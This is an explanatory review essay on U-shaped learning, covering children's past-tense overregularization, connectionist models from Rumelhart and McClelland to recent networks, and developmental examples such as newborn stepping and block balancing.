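A child who considered both forms equally correct would have no reason to object. Maratsos could reply that the competition is nearly over for this verb, so the child already prefers "read" but still says "readed" now and then. Ramscar and Yarlett's model also allows a child to object to a form they still use, because the regular pattern interferes when the child goes from a meaning to a word, which listening doesn't require. But the four-year-olds they tested often failed to prefer the correct form of words they had overregularized,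 so we would expect many children not to object at all. Preemption and entrenchment can explain why the child rejects "readed", but explaining why the child still says it requires one of the other accounts.

One exchange proves little, and the child may simply have disliked being mimicked. But Marcus and colleagues cite other reports of children who correct parents for copying their errors. Children also often correct their own overregularizations, and Marcus and colleagues know of no report of a child changing a correct irregular form into a wrong one. Many children therefore probably prefer the correct form of a verb while still making errors with it. This makes retrieval failure a good explanation of occasional slips with common verbs such as "go". Competition better explains long periods of frequent errors like Abe's, and both may well occur in the same child.

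### The child keeps hearing "went"

On all these accounts, the child keeps hearing "went" throughout the dip. This could make the word easier to retrieve, strengthen it against its competitor, or show the child that people don't say "goed". *Overregularization in language acquisition* reports that children make fewer errors with verbs whose irregular past tense their parents use more often. This relationship held for 18 of 19 children, with an average correlation of −0.34. Continued exposure therefore probably matters, but every account predicts this, so the finding does not help to choose between them.

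The older children in Ramscar and Yarlett's study improved only slightly during a 20-minute session in which they didn't hear the correct plurals, and they had already heard those plurals for years. Researchers can't ethically keep a child from hearing "went" for months to find out whether the child would start saying it again anyway.

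## Did the first neural network models reproduce the dip, or was it built in?

Marcus explains "goed" with two mechanisms, a memory for irregular forms and a rule that adds -ed. In 1986 the psychologists David Rumelhart and James McClelland presented a model that had neither in *On Learning the Past Tenses of English Verbs*. It was a connectionist network, the name researchers then used for an artificial neural network offered as a model of the mind. They reported that the network first got common irregular verbs right, then overregularized them, and later got them right again. Critics soon traced this dip to the order in which the network had received the verbs.

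### How the network turned "come" into "came"

The network received the sounds of a verb's plain form and had to produce the sounds of its past tense. Each of its 460 input units connected to each of its 460 output units, with no units in between, for a total of 211,600 adjustable weights.

Each unit could only be on or off, so Rumelhart and McClelland needed a way to write a word as a pattern of active units. They split it into overlapping groups of three sounds, counting the edge of the word as a sound. "Came" becomes edge-k-a, k-a-m and a-m-edge. They then described each group by rough features, such as whether a sound is a vowel and where in the mouth the speaker makes it. For example, one unit stands for a sound from the back of the mouth followed by two from the front, so "came" and many other words activate it. Each group of three activates 16 units, plus most of the units for similar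 features. Because similar-sounding verbs share many units, what the network learned about one carried over to the others.

To produce a past tense, each output unit adds up the weights of its connections from the active input units. If the sum is $n$, the unit comes on with probability

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(n-\theta)/T}}$$

where $\theta$ is the unit's threshold and $T$ sets how random its behavior is. When $n$ equals the threshold, the unit comes on half the time. When $n$ exceeds it by $3T$, the unit comes on about 95% of the time.

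During training, the program then compares each output unit with the correct past tense. If a unit is off when it should be on, the program adds 1 to the weights from all the active input units and lowers the unit's threshold by 1. If a unit is on when it should be off, the program subtracts 1 from those weights and raises the threshold by 1. If the unit is right, nothing changes.

Rumelhart and McClelland sorted 506 verbs by how common they are. They first trained the network on the ten most common, going through them ten times. Eight of these, including "come", "go" and "take", are irregular, and two, "look" and "live", are regular. They then added 410 less common verbs, 334 of them regular, and went through all 420 another 190 times. They kept the 86 rarest verbs for testing.

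### Why the irregular verbs got worse

After the first ten passes, the network did well on the common irregular verbs, but its performance on them fell as soon as the 410 new verbs were added. From about the 11th pass to the 30th, regularized forms such as "gived" and "gaved" were together stronger than the correct form. After that, the correct forms were stronger again, and by the end the network made almost no errors on any of the 420 verbs. Performance on the two common regular verbs did not dip.

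This dip is deeper than the one in children. In the network, the wrong forms outweighed the correct ones across all eight verbs. That did not happen in any month for the four children whose records Marcus and colleagues examined most closely. The comparison is only rough, because the network did not choose its answers freely. Rumelhart and McClelland gave it four candidates for each irregular verb, such as "gave", "give", "gived" and "gaved", and measured how well each fitted the active output units. They estimated that free choice throughout training would have taken more than three years of computer time.

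They explain the cause with a much smaller network of eight input and eight output units. Each input activates one unit from 1 to 3, one from 4 to 6, and either 7 or 8. The regular pattern keeps the first two units and swaps 7 and 8, so 2-4-7 becomes 2-4-8. Of the 18 possible inputs, only 1-4-7 is an exception, and it stays the same.

Rumelhart and McClelland first trained this network on the exception and one regular example, 20 times each, after which it got each output unit right close to 90% of the time. They then trained it on all 18 inputs. After ten passes, it applied the regular pattern to the exception and produced 1-4-8. After 40, it still got the last two units wrong more than half the time, but after 500 it was nearly always right.

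The network loses and then recovers the correct answer for the exception because it learns only from mistakes. At first, 17 of every 18 lessons call for a swap, and the corrections strengthen connections that the exception also uses. Once the network gets the regular inputs right, they cause few corrections. Most remaining mistakes then come from the exception, so training adjusts the weights to fit it. Similarly, "give" shares most of its sounds with "live", and hundreds of regular verbs strengthen the connections that add a final "d".

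#### Did the early lessons survive?

In this model, the correct form does not lie intact beneath the regular one. Rumelhart and McClelland point out that the network needs different weights to produce the exception among 18 lessons than it did with only two. It has to find a new solution, so the recovery looks more like relearning than like the return of something hidden.

One of their results suggests that the network kept little of use from its early training. The second batch of verbs included 76 new irregular ones. Within two or three passes, the network did as well on these as on the eight common irregular verbs, which it had already trained on for ten passes, and it even seemed to do slightly better on the new ones. But the common verbs include some of the hardest, such as "go", so this is not a clean test of savings. A fair test would compare performance on the same verbs with that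 of a network that had skipped the first ten passes. The common verbs also stayed in the training set throughout the dip, so their recovery alone does not show that the network had retained anything.

### How it handled new verbs

The 86 held-back verbs were used to test whether the network had learned a general pattern. This time it could produce any string of sounds. For 48 of the 72 regular verbs, its only clear answer was the correct past tense. For another 12, it gave the correct form along with at least one other. It gave only wrong answers for six verbs and no clear answer for the remaining six, including "jump" and "soak". Some errors were odd, such as "typted" for "typed" and "membled" for "mailed".

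Ling's *Learning the Past Tense of English Verbs* (1994) counts every wrong or ambiguous answer as an error, which gives an error rate of 33.3% for the regular verbs and 93% for the 14 irregular ones. The second figure makes the network look worse than it was, because it had not been trained on "catch" or "dig", and a person who had never heard "caught" would probably say "catched" too. Its answers even included "wept" and "clung", which follow patterns it had learned from similar verbs. Its errors on regular verbs are a more serious failing, because adults can add -ed to almost any verb.

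The network also resembled children in ways that its designers had not planned. Like children, it tended to leave verbs that already end in "t" or "d" unchanged. As training went on, errors like "camed" became more common relative to errors like "comed", and Kuczaj had found the same shift in children.

### The objection to the training schedule

In their 1988 critique *On Language and Connectionism*, the psychologist Steven Pinker and the linguist Alan Prince point out that the dip begins exactly where the first set of verbs gives way to the second, when the share of regular verbs in the training set jumps from 20% to 80%. If the share had fallen instead, the network could have started by regularizing everything and learned the exceptions later. The modelers' choice of training data therefore determined the shape of the curve.

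Rumelhart and McClelland had already conceded that their schedule exaggerated the change, and they did not claim that parents suddenly start using more regular verbs. They suggested that children learn the past tense only of verbs they already know well in the present tense. Children's vocabulary grows very fast at some point, and since the most common verbs are mostly irregular, the verbs they add then should be mostly regular.

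Pinker and Prince tested this by counting the verbs that three children used, in samples of 713 utterances from each of five stages of development. The table compares the stage before each child began to overregularize with the stage at which the errors began. (For Sarah, it leaves out a single earlier "heared", which may have been a mispronunciation.)

| Learner | Just before the errors | When the errors began |
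|---|---|---|
| Network | 20% of 10 verbs regular | 80% of 420 verbs regular |
| Adam | 43% of 44 verbs regular | 55% of 83 verbs regular |
| Eve | 51% of 49 verbs regular | 45% of 53 verbs regular |
| Sarah | 43% of 58 verbs regular | 51% of 84 verbs regular |

The share of regular verbs rose somewhat for Adam and Sarah and fell for Eve. Adam's vocabulary nearly doubled, so a burst of new verbs may have contributed to his errors, but Eve began to make errors after adding hardly any new verbs. The samples are small and must have missed many verbs that the children knew, but they would have been unlikely to miss a change as large as the network's.

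The network's training data also differed from what children hear. In the second phase, every verb appeared equally often, so there were four regular past tenses for each irregular one. In the speech of the three children's parents, irregular verbs were two and a half to five times as frequent as regular ones. Pinker and Prince wonder whether the network would ever have overregularized the eight common irregular verbs if it had been trained on each of them 190 times before the 410 new verbs were added.

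Plurals are another problem for the explanation. Only four of the 25 most frequent nouns for concrete, countable things have irregular plurals, so irregular plurals never dominate a child's vocabulary of plurals. Yet in the recordings, Adam said "feet" nine times and Sarah said it 18 times before first saying "foots".

Marcus and colleagues later confirmed the objection with more data, finding that children's error rates did not rise with the number or share of regular verbs in their vocabulary or in their parents' speech. This is good evidence that a shift in the mix of verbs does not cause the dip in children. Pinker and Prince suggest instead that a child may at first know "go" and "went" without realizing that one is the past tense of the other. The child has no examples to learn the regular pattern from until they have matched enough of these pairs.

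#### Rules can produce a dip too

Pinker and Prince also argue that being a network explains less of the model's success than it seems to. They sketch a simple program that learns explicit rules. Each rule gains strength with every verb that fits it, and the program chooses the past tense with the highest product of strength and fit.

Suppose the rule behind "spoke" has a strength of 1 and a fit of 0.75 with "speak", while the -ed rule has a strength of 2 and a fit of 0.2. Multiplying strength by fit gives "spoke" a score of 0.75 and "speaked" a score of 0.4, so the program produces "spoke". After training on more regular verbs, the strength of the -ed rule reaches 4, "speaked" scores 0.8, and the program gets wrong a verb it used to get right. A dip can therefore arise wherever patterns compete and gain strength from examples, whether or not the learner uses rules.

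They make a similar point about the kinds of irregular verbs that cause the most errors. Rumelhart and McClelland ranked six classes of verbs, such as those like "blow" and those like "sing", by how strongly the network regularized them. Early in the dip, this ranking had a correlation of 0.77 with the ranking for children, but over the whole dip the correlation was only 0.31. Simply counting how many verbs share each vowel change gives 0.71. Children seem to make more errors where fewer verbs share a change, a pattern that many theories could explain.

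Some of their other criticisms concern how the network represented words. "Ring" and "wring" sound the same but have the past tenses "rang" and "wrung", and a network that receives only sounds cannot tell them apart. Kirov and Cotterell (2018) explain in *Recurrent Neural Networks in Linguistic Theory* that the coding in groups of three also gave "slit" and "silt" no groups in common, though the words contain the same sounds. They show that later networks overcame most of these limitations. But better coding does not resolve the objection that the schedule caused the dip.

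### Networks without the jump

Answering that objection required producing a dip without a sudden change in the data. The psychologists Kim Plunkett and Virginia Marchman tried to do this in two papers. In *U-shaped learning and frequency effects in a multi-layered perceptron* (1991), they added a hidden layer, a set of units between input and output. A hidden layer lets the network respond to combinations of sounds instead of only adding up separate contributions from each input unit. They concluded that a network without one probably could not learn a realistic mixture of regular and irregular verbs.

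Plunkett, in *Connectionists Approaches to Language Processing and Acquisition*, describes simulations with this design. The networks had 20 input units, 20 hidden units and 20 output units, and learned 500 invented verbs of three sounds each. Six units coded each sound, and the remaining two stood for the ending. The verbs fell into four classes:

- Some took an ending, like "walk" and "walked".
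- Some changed their vowel, like "ring" and "rang".
- Some stayed the same, like "hit".
- Some had a past tense unrelated to the plain form, like "go" and "went".

The networks learned from the same 500 verbs throughout. Between simulations, Plunkett varied how many verbs each class contained and how often each verb appeared. In one set of simulations, he assigned verbs to classes at random, except that only verbs with a suitable vowel could join the vowel-change class. In another, the sound of a verb gave a clue to its class, as it does in English. The clues improved learning, but the networks still overregularized. They also had great difficulty with large numbers of verbs like "go". A language must therefore have few such verbs for a network of this kind to learn it, and English has very few.

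In Plunkett and Marchman's networks, individual irregular verbs switched back and forth between correct and regularized forms at different times and rates, rather than all together in one large dip. Kirov and Cotterell report that Plunkett and Marchman call this pattern a "micro" U-shape. It can arise when the training data is fixed, because correcting one verb changes weights that other verbs also use.

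This fits what Marchman had seen in children. In *Rules and Regularities in the Acquisition of the English Past Tense*, Marchman (1988) asked 38 children aged three to nine for the past tenses of 52 verbs, 40 of them irregular. The five-year-olds made the most errors, but even they got only 36.8% of the verbs wrong on average. She argued that it is misleading to say a child is in a stage of overregularization when most of the child's answers are correct.

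The fixed-vocabulary networks do not explain why children begin to make errors with different verbs at around the same time. In their second paper, *From rote learning to system building* (1993), Plunkett and Marchman trained a network on a vocabulary that grew gradually. They argue that with such growth, a single network can move from producing correct, memorized forms early on to treating verbs systematically and making errors with irregular ones. This answers the complaint about a sudden jump, but the network's data still change as it learns, so the fixed-vocabulary simulations are the stronger reply to the claim that a dip requires a change in the data.

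Jackson, Constandse and Cottrell note that the 1991 network showed U-shaped learning but never completely mastered the past tense. This weakens it as a model of children, who eventually stop making almost all past-tense errors.

### What the dispute settled

By the early 1990s, much of the argument had moved from the dip to how well different programs handled verbs they had never seen. Supporters of networks had challenged their critics to build a working alternative, and Ling did so in 1994. His program builds decision trees, branching series of questions about a verb's sounds, with one tree for each position in the past-tense form. People can read the result as a set of rules. In Ling's comparisons, the program did much better on new verbs than the networks, though a later network outperformed it. These comparisons show which program generalizes better, but they do little to explain why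 children get worse at using "went".

Looking back after 25 years, Seidenberg and Plaut (2012) find it unclear who won the debate, although they believe that the study of language has absorbed the model's main ideas. Rumelhart and McClelland did show that a network with no explicit rules and no separate list of exceptions can lose the exceptions to a pattern and regain them while keeping the pattern. Pinker and Prince's criticisms do not refute this result, but they undermine it as an explanation of children's errors.

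The most famous dip in a neural network came from an abrupt change in its training data, so it is a poor model of a child, whose verbs change gradually. It is a closer parallel to an AI system that developers train on one body of data and then on another. One important difference is that Rumelhart and McClelland kept the original ten verbs in the second training set, so the network was still corrected on "went" in every pass until it recovered.

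## Can a network lose and regain exceptions when its training data never change?

Plunkett and Marchman's simulations suggested that a network can lose and regain exceptions this way, since individual verbs moved in and out of the regular pattern while the vocabulary stayed the same. But verbs differ in their sounds and in how many other verbs resemble them, so it is hard to tell what causes any one error. Matthia Sabatelli avoids this problem in *The Dynamics of Quasiregular Neural Learning* by replacing the verbs with points on a curve.

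### A curve with an exception in it

The network receives a number $x$ between 0 and 1 and has to output the height of a curve at that point. The regular pattern is a wave, $\sin(2\pi x)$, but between 0.55 and 0.70 the correct height is 0.8 above the wave. At $x = 0.625$, for example, the regular answer would be −0.71, but the correct answer is 0.09.

Sabatelli trained the network, which had two hidden layers of 128 units, on 256 points for 1,200 passes. About 15% of the points came from the exception region. The proportions of regular and exceptional points stayed the same from the first pass to the last.

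To follow the exceptions, Sabatelli subtracted the regular answer from the network's output and averaged the result over the middle of the exception region:

$$\Delta_t = \text{average of } \hat f_t(x) - \sin(2\pi x) \text{ for } 0.58 < x < 0.67$$

Here $\hat f_t(x)$ is the network's output after $t$ passes. The measure is 0 if the network treats the exceptions as regular and 0.8 if it gets them right. When the network does worse, the measure shows whether its answers are moving toward the regular pattern, as when a child says "goed", or becoming wrong in some other way. An ordinary error score would show only that the network was doing worse.

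Averaged over 20 runs with different random starting weights, the measure reached about 0.65 early in training, fell to 0.43, and then rose toward 0.8. While it fell, the error on the exceptions increased several-fold and the error on the regular points kept shrinking.

The dip was much deeper when exceptions were rare. Sabatelli varied their share of the training points from 2.5% to 40%. At 2.5%, or about six of 256 points, the measure rose above 0.5 and then dropped by about 0.5, so the network came close to treating the exceptions as regular before it recovered. At 40%, the measure dropped almost not at all.

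The dip also depends on the regular curve, not just on how rare the exceptions are. Sabatelli tried three other regular curves with the same exception region and the same offset of 0.8. Two produced a dip, and in one of these the measure fell from 0.768 to 0.412. With the third curve, it fell by only 0.005. Sabatelli does not settle why the curves give different results.

### Why fixed data are enough

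A small invented example shows how a learner can get worse at something that it is still practicing. Take a model with no hidden layer, whose output is just a weighted sum of its inputs, and train it on two examples. Let $e_1$ and $e_2$ be its errors, meaning its output minus the correct answer. The two examples have similar inputs, so correcting one also moves the model's answer to the other. Suppose that under gradient descent with very small steps the errors change like this:

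$$\frac{de_1}{dt} = -0.55\,e_1 - 0.45\,e_2 \qquad \frac{de_2}{dt} = -0.45\,e_1 - 0.55\,e_2$$

Adding the equations shows that the sum of the errors, the part the examples share, shrinks at rate 1. Subtracting them shows that the difference shrinks at rate 0.1, ten times more slowly. If the errors start at 1 and 3, the solution is

$$e_1 = 2e^{-t} - e^{-0.1t} \qquad e_2 = 2e^{-t} + e^{-0.1t}$$

| Time | First error | Second error | Sum of squared errors |
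|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 3 | 10 |
| 0.77 | 0 | 1.85 | 3.43 |
| 3.3 | −0.65 | 0.79 | 1.04 |
| 10 | −0.37 | 0.37 | 0.27 |
| 30 | −0.05 | 0.05 | 0.005 |

The model's answer to the first example starts too high, is exactly right at time 0.77, and then falls too low before the error slowly fades. At time 0.77 the first example produces no correction, but the answer to the second is still 1.85 too high, and lowering that answer also lowers the first. The first answer stops falling at about time 3.3, when the correction from its own error has grown large enough to cancel the effect of the second example.

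The total error falls throughout training, so nothing has gone wrong. The model makes the big correction that both examples need before the fine one that tells them apart. Real networks similarly tend to learn the broad shape of a pattern before its details, and Sabatelli suggests that this tendency is connected to the dip.

The dip also depends on where the errors start. If both had started at 1, their difference would have been zero, and both would have shrunk steadily.

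### Right by accident

At 0.77 the two-example model gives the correct answer to the first example, but it would be odd to say that it has learned that answer, because its output is just passing through the right value on the way down. The same may be true of much of the early success in Sabatelli's experiment.

An untrained network usually outputs close to zero for every input. The wave averages about −0.70 in the middle of the exception region, so a network that outputs zero everywhere scores 0.70 before it has been trained on any exceptions, on a measure where 0.8 is perfect.

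The same calculation matches the pattern of dips on the other curves. An output of zero scores about 0.89 and 0.69 on the two additional curves that produced a dip. On the curve that did not, it scores about −0.48, which puts the network on the opposite side of the regular answer from the exceptions. The results with rare exceptions also fit, because six points seem unlikely to have pulled the network most of the way to the correct answer so early.

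The early success may not have been entirely accidental, since the error on the exceptions did fall at first, by a factor of 1.5 to 2. But a small shift of the whole curve could have caused that fall. Training the same network on the wave alone would be a useful control. If its score also began high and then sank, at least that much of the early success could have occurred without any training on the exceptions.

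The experiment shows that a network can move toward a regular pattern, away from exceptions it is still being trained on, and then recover. It is weaker evidence that the network lost something it had learned. It also can't show whether the network retained hidden information about the exceptions during the dip, because Sabatelli measured only outputs and the exceptional points remained in the training set throughout.

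### Verbs that flip back and forth

Verbs are a better test of whether a network can lose something it knows, because a network is much less likely to produce a word like "clung" by accident. Kirov and Cotterell returned to the English past tense in 2018 with an encoder-decoder, a design that engineers had developed for machine translation. One part of the network reads the verb sound by sound, and another produces the past tense the same way. They used 4,039 verbs, 168 of them irregular, and trained the network on 80% of the set for 100 passes, with each verb appearing once per pass. Unlike in the 1986 training schedule, they added no verbs during training.

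The irregular verbs did not dip together. Some of them did switch between forms before settling:

- "Cling" became "clinged" at the 5th pass, "clung" at the 11th, "clinged" again by the 14th, "clung" at the 18th, "clinged" at the 21st, and "clung" at the 28th. It was right for good only from the 40th.
- "Mislead" was "misled" at the 19th pass but "misleaded" at the 24th and again at the 30th. It was right from the 41st.
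- "Fly" first became "flew" at the 31st pass, went back to "flied" three times, and settled only at the 70th.

These are real losses and recoveries on fixed data, but they may reflect smaller changes in the network than they seem to, because the outputs show only its first choice. If "clung" and "clinged" are nearly tied, a tiny change in the weights could swap them and leave the correct form a close second, which would count as hidden, or nearly so. Measuring the probability of "clung" during the passes with the wrong form would show whether this happened. The outputs alone cannot show it, and since "cling" came up in every pass, the network could also have relearned "clung" each time.

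The flips also differ from a child's dip because all three verbs in the list were wrong at first, whereas the child says "went" before "goed". Corkery, Matusevych and Goldwater (2019), in *Are we there yet?*, trained the same kind of network many times and confirmed that it ends up nearly perfect on the verbs it has practiced. But it learned the regular verbs very quickly and the irregular ones slowly, and after ten passes it got only 6.5% of the irregular verbs right on average.

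Corkery and colleagues focused mainly on a different claim by Kirov and Cotterell, that the network treats invented verbs such as "spling" the way people do. They trained 20 networks with different random starting weights, half on Kirov and Cotterell's verbs and half on a slightly larger set. The correlation with people's answers ranged from 0.15 to 0.56 for regular forms and from 0.23 to 0.41 for irregular ones. Kirov and Cotterell's figures, which came from one network, were near the top of the range. The network matched people best on invented verbs after ten passes, when it still failed on nearly all the real irregular verbs. So it did not resemble a person on both real and invented verbs at any point in training.

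Two later studies of Spanish verbs likewise found that networks extend irregular patterns differently from people, as their titles announce: *Transformers over-extend what humans underlearn* (2025) and *Character-aware Transformers Learn an Irregular Morphological Pattern Yet None Generalize Like Humans* (2026). (A transformer is the type of network behind current language models.)

#### Do networks as a class fail to regress?

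Some linguists conclude that the problem lies in neural networks themselves. In *Why Linguistics Will Thrive in the 21st Century*, Kodner, Payne and Heinz (2023) argue that after forty years of work, networks still don't get worse where children do. They add that children often say things like "feeled" but very rarely make the opposite mistake, such as "wang" for "winged", which in English accounts for about 0.2% of what they produce. Networks do not reliably show this difference. Corkery and colleagues found that their networks preferred an irregular form for four of the invented verbs, where people nearly always chose the regular one.

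The criticism holds for the way networks usually learn verbs, but not for all networks. In *Modeling Overregularization in Children with Small Language Models*, Haga and colleagues (2024) tracked which verb forms small language models favored during training, rather than teaching a network to convert one form into another. Some verbs followed clear U-shaped curves. The kinds of errors the models favored did not fully match children's, so the second half of the criticism still applies. These curves show that a preference returned, but not whether the model had kept it in some form or learned it again.

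Dips in single items may be common in language models and easy to miss because, as with the children's verbs, an average can look steady while particular items get worse. *Characterizing Learning Curves During Language Model Pre-Training* (2023) tracked the error on individual passages while the mix of training text stayed constant. The average error over all the text fell smoothly, but the error on single passages had sudden rises as well as falls. These curves, too, record only performance, so they can't show whether knowledge was hidden during a dip or lost and relearned.

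A low overall error rate can also hide one small group of hard exceptions. In *Not All Irregularity Is Equal* (2026), networks learned the Japanese past tense, and a single irregular type that made up less than 1% of the data caused 30–43% of the remaining errors. Removing only that type improved the networks' performance on new verbs more than removing all the irregular verbs did. These results concern errors that remained after training, not a dip, but they agree with Sabatelli's finding that the effect of exceptions depends on more than their number.

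### A robot with two swapped commands

Tinker, Doya and Tani (2025), in *Curiosity-Driven Development of Action and Language in Robots Through Self-Exploration*, examined the network's internals during a dip in performance. Their simulated robots, each with two wheels, an arm and a small camera, learned to carry out commands such as "push red cube". Each command combined one of six verbs, one of six colors and one of five objects. The robots practiced by exploring and earned a reward when they carried out a command.

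In one experiment, robots learned commands that meant what they said, except for two whose meanings were swapped. "Watch magenta pillar" meant to be near the green pole, and "be near green pole" meant to watch the magenta pillar. Nine of the ten robots had some early success with the swapped commands, then got worse, and later did better than before. Ten robots that learned the same two commands without the swap improved steadily. By the end, the success rate on the swapped commands averaged 51% but ranged from 5% to 90%.

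The researchers then plotted one robot's internal representations of the commands at three checkpoints, using a method that squeezes many numbers into a few dimensions:

| Point in training | Where the swapped commands lay |
|---|---|
| 15,000 epochs | No clear grouping of any commands |
| 30,000 epochs | "Watch magenta pillar" with the other "watch" commands, and "be near green pole" with the other "be near" commands |
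| 60,000 epochs | Each near the commands whose action it actually required |

This is good evidence of reorganization, at least in that robot. The network first grouped the two exceptions with the regular pattern and then separated them from it. Tinker and colleagues say the general pattern "overwrites" the earlier exceptions, which would mean the robot's first knowledge of them was erased and it relearned them.

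The plots don't establish that much, because a trace of the old pairing could survive in dimensions they leave out. The researchers also did not test whether the robot relearned the swapped commands faster than it would have learned new ones. However, the robot kept earning rewards for the swapped actions during the dip, so it could have relearned them, and that is the more natural reading.

It is also uncertain how much the robots had learned before the dip. Tinker and colleagues believe that they began by memorizing individual pairs of commands and actions. A related experiment supports this view, since success on practiced commands rose well before success on new ones. But a robot that moves about before it understands the command will sometimes end up near the green pole by chance. Once it learns what "watch" means, it will reliably do the wrong thing. This shift from chance success to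 consistent error would produce the same dip, much as a flat output may have done for Sabatelli's network.

The training data in this study were not strictly fixed either. The rules never changed, but the robot's behavior produced the examples it learned from, so those examples changed as its behavior did.

### A U across models, not within one

The phrase "U-shaped learning" now also has a quite different meaning. In *Tracing Morphology, Semantics, and Divergence in Language Acquisition*, Shirin Abkenar, Fu and colleagues (2026) used checkpoints from several model families to test how language models acquire English word forms. They gave a model the start of a sentence, such as "Most cats eat most", and compared the probabilities of a correct and an incorrect ending, here "mice" and "mouse".

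Averaged over all 32 such tests, the performance of the models in the Pythia family changed little at first. The correct forms began to gain before the models had been trained on 100 million tokens (words or pieces of words), and leveled off somewhere between 1 billion and 10 billion tokens. By then the models favored the correct form by a factor of roughly 30 to 35. This average shows no dip, although it could hide dips in individual tests.

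Shirin Abkenar and colleagues call one result U-shaped. It concerns the sentence "Smiles indicate", which should end in "happiness", not "happy". Pythia models with 410 million and 1 billion parameters (weights) preferred "happiness", the 6.9-billion model preferred "happy", and the 12-billion model preferred "happiness" again. The researchers suggest that the 6.9-billion model learned the frequent pairing of "smiles" with "happy", and that the largest could reconcile this pairing with the grammar. They did not test this explanation, and a single sentence is very little evidence.

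More importantly, these are four separate networks. The 6.9-billion-parameter model never had the smaller model's preference for "happiness", so it could not have lost it, and the question of whether a lost preference was hidden or relearned does not arise. The tests also never offered a model an overregularized form like "mouses" or "writed", so the study provides little evidence about whether language models go through a period of preferring such forms.

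### How to find out whether the exception survived

If a network overregularizes because a general rule overrides an intact memory, it might be possible to find the rule and weaken it. Blackwell's blog post *Rule or Rote?* describes an attempt to do the reverse in language models of three sizes. Blackwell found the internal pattern that responded most cleanly to -ed in the largest model and strengthened it to see whether the model would start to produce "goed". Strengthening the pattern had no effect, and a random change of the same strength produced "goed" more often. Other methods did no better. The failed search is weak evidence that no such pattern exists, but it doesn't support the idea that a separate rule overrides a preserved "went".

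A more direct method is to take a checkpoint from the point where accuracy on the exceptions is lowest and continue training without those exceptions. If the correct answers come back anyway, the network must have retained the information needed to produce them.

For the two-example model, one can work out the result by hand. At its worst point the first error is −0.65 and the second is 0.79. Remove the first example and train on the second alone, so that the equations become

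$$\frac{de_1}{dt} = -0.45\,e_2 \qquad \frac{de_2}{dt} = -0.55\,e_2$$

As the second error shrinks to zero, as before, it pulls the first answer down by a further $0.45 \times 0.79 / 0.55$, or about 0.65. The first error therefore ends at about −1.29, twice as large as at the bottom of the dip, and stays there. In this model, the correct answer returned in the original run only because the first example was still in the training data to correct the error, not because the answer had been hidden during the dip.

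## Do children lose and regain other abilities for the same reason?

Children lose and regain many abilities besides the past tense, and the causes differ. *U-Shaped Development* (Pauls, Macha and Petermann, 2013) reviews three explanations from the psychologist Robert Siegler. A child may adopt a more systematic method that gives wrong answers until the child learns its limits, as seems to happen when children balance blocks. A new task may take up so much attention that the child misses details, which may be why one-year-olds confuse similar-sounding words. Or two things may grow steadily but at different speeds, as a baby's weight and strength do in the months when newborn stepping disappears.

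### Newborn stepping

Most newborns make stepping movements when held upright with their feet on a table. *Neurodevelopmental trajectories from birth to childhood and their impairments* (Rubeca, Sylos-Labini et al., 2026) describes this as a reflex of the first two months. For much of the time between then and when they walk on their own, typically at 10 to 15 months, children hardly step at all when held upright.

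Researchers used to think that the maturing brain suppressed the reflex. The psychologist Esther Thelen doubted this because babies who had stopped stepping still kicked when they lay on their backs, with the same leg movements and muscle activity. She proposed that babies put on fat faster than muscle, so that their legs become too heavy to lift. Anderson, Kobayashi and colleagues (2016), in *Effects of support surface and optic flow on step-like movements*, summarize three experiments that Thelen and colleagues published in 1984:

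- Faster weight gain between two and four weeks of age predicted a larger drop in stepping at four weeks.
- Four-week-olds stepped less when the researchers added weights to their legs.
- Babies stepped more when the researchers lowered their legs into a tank of water, which made the legs easier to lift.

The water experiment is good evidence that the weight of a baby's legs hides the stepping pattern without removing it. Water makes the legs lighter, but it can't give a baby the ability to alternate them. Daily practice also keeps babies stepping, according to *Human Locomotion in Hypogravity*, and Thelen attributed this to stronger muscles.

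But heavy legs may not be the whole explanation. In 2015 Marianne Barbu-Roth and colleagues found that two-month-olds stepped more when an adult held them in the air than when their feet touched a hard surface, even though their legs weighed the same in both positions. The babies' legs tended to fold under them on the hard surface, so they may have had trouble supporting their bodies rather than lifting their legs.

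Anderson and colleagues repeated the comparison with 18 babies aged 6 to 13 months. The nine who could not yet crawl stepped more in the air, while the nine crawlers stepped equally often in both positions. But the non-crawlers' legs rarely folded. Most of these babies pushed both legs down stiffly and seemed frozen in place, so different things may prevent stepping at two months and at eight. The sample was small, and the researchers excluded 15 of the 33 babies they tested, mostly for fussing or crying.

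Thelen's results could fit either explanation, because extra weight makes a leg harder to lift and also gives the other leg more to support. *The Otteroo*, a paper on physical therapy for infants, notes that nobody has directly tested how babies' leg strength relates to their weight. Under both explanations, though, the stepping pattern remains after babies stop stepping.

Recordings of muscle activity suggest that children learning to walk reuse the patterns of newborn stepping and also develop new ones. According to *Evolutionary and Developmental Modules*, newborns step with two basic patterns of muscle activity, and toddlers taking their first independent steps show the same two plus two new ones. *Generating variability from motor primitives during infant locomotor development*, which followed 18 infants from birth to about 14 months, suggests that the early patterns also split into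 finer ones and become more regular.

Stepping is also unlearned. Premature babies do it, and so do babies born without most of their brain, which indicates that the spinal cord and brainstem can produce it. It is a clear example of a hidden disposition, but it provides little evidence about whether a learned disposition would survive a reorganization of the brain.

### Balancing blocks

In *If you want to get ahead, get a theory*, Karmiloff-Smith and Inhelder studied how children balance blocks on a narrow metal bar. Some blocks balanced in the middle, while others had a visible weight at one end or metal hidden inside. The researchers interviewed 44 schoolchildren in Geneva, aged about four and a half to nine and a half, and saw 23 of them again about a year later.

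*Introduction* (Thomas and Johnson, 2025) describes how children of different ages tried to balance blocks on a bar. Four- and five-year-olds moved a block back and forth, letting go and catching it, until they felt it balance. Six- and seven-year-olds believed that things balance at their middle, so they kept trying the middle even with unevenly weighted blocks and made more errors than the younger children. Eight- and nine-year-olds paused to consider the weight first, and some could explain that a block may be heavier on one side.

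Karmiloff-Smith and Inhelder suggest that a six-year-old doesn't stick with what works because the child has a theory that everything balances in the middle. A block that balances off-center contradicts this theory, even though a child who only wanted the block to stay up would see it as a success.

In this exploratory study, the children first tried the blocks in any order, and the researchers then improvised further problems, so the results describe typical behavior rather than precise error rates. The researchers also warn against treating the sequence as fixed stages. Of the 22 children who also built toy railway circuits, some tested a theory in one task but cared only about success in the other. *Prompting Children's Belief Revision About Balance* (2020) gives similar ages, with the belief that objects balance at their middle appearing at around six and attention to weight at around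 seven or eight.

#### Representational redescription

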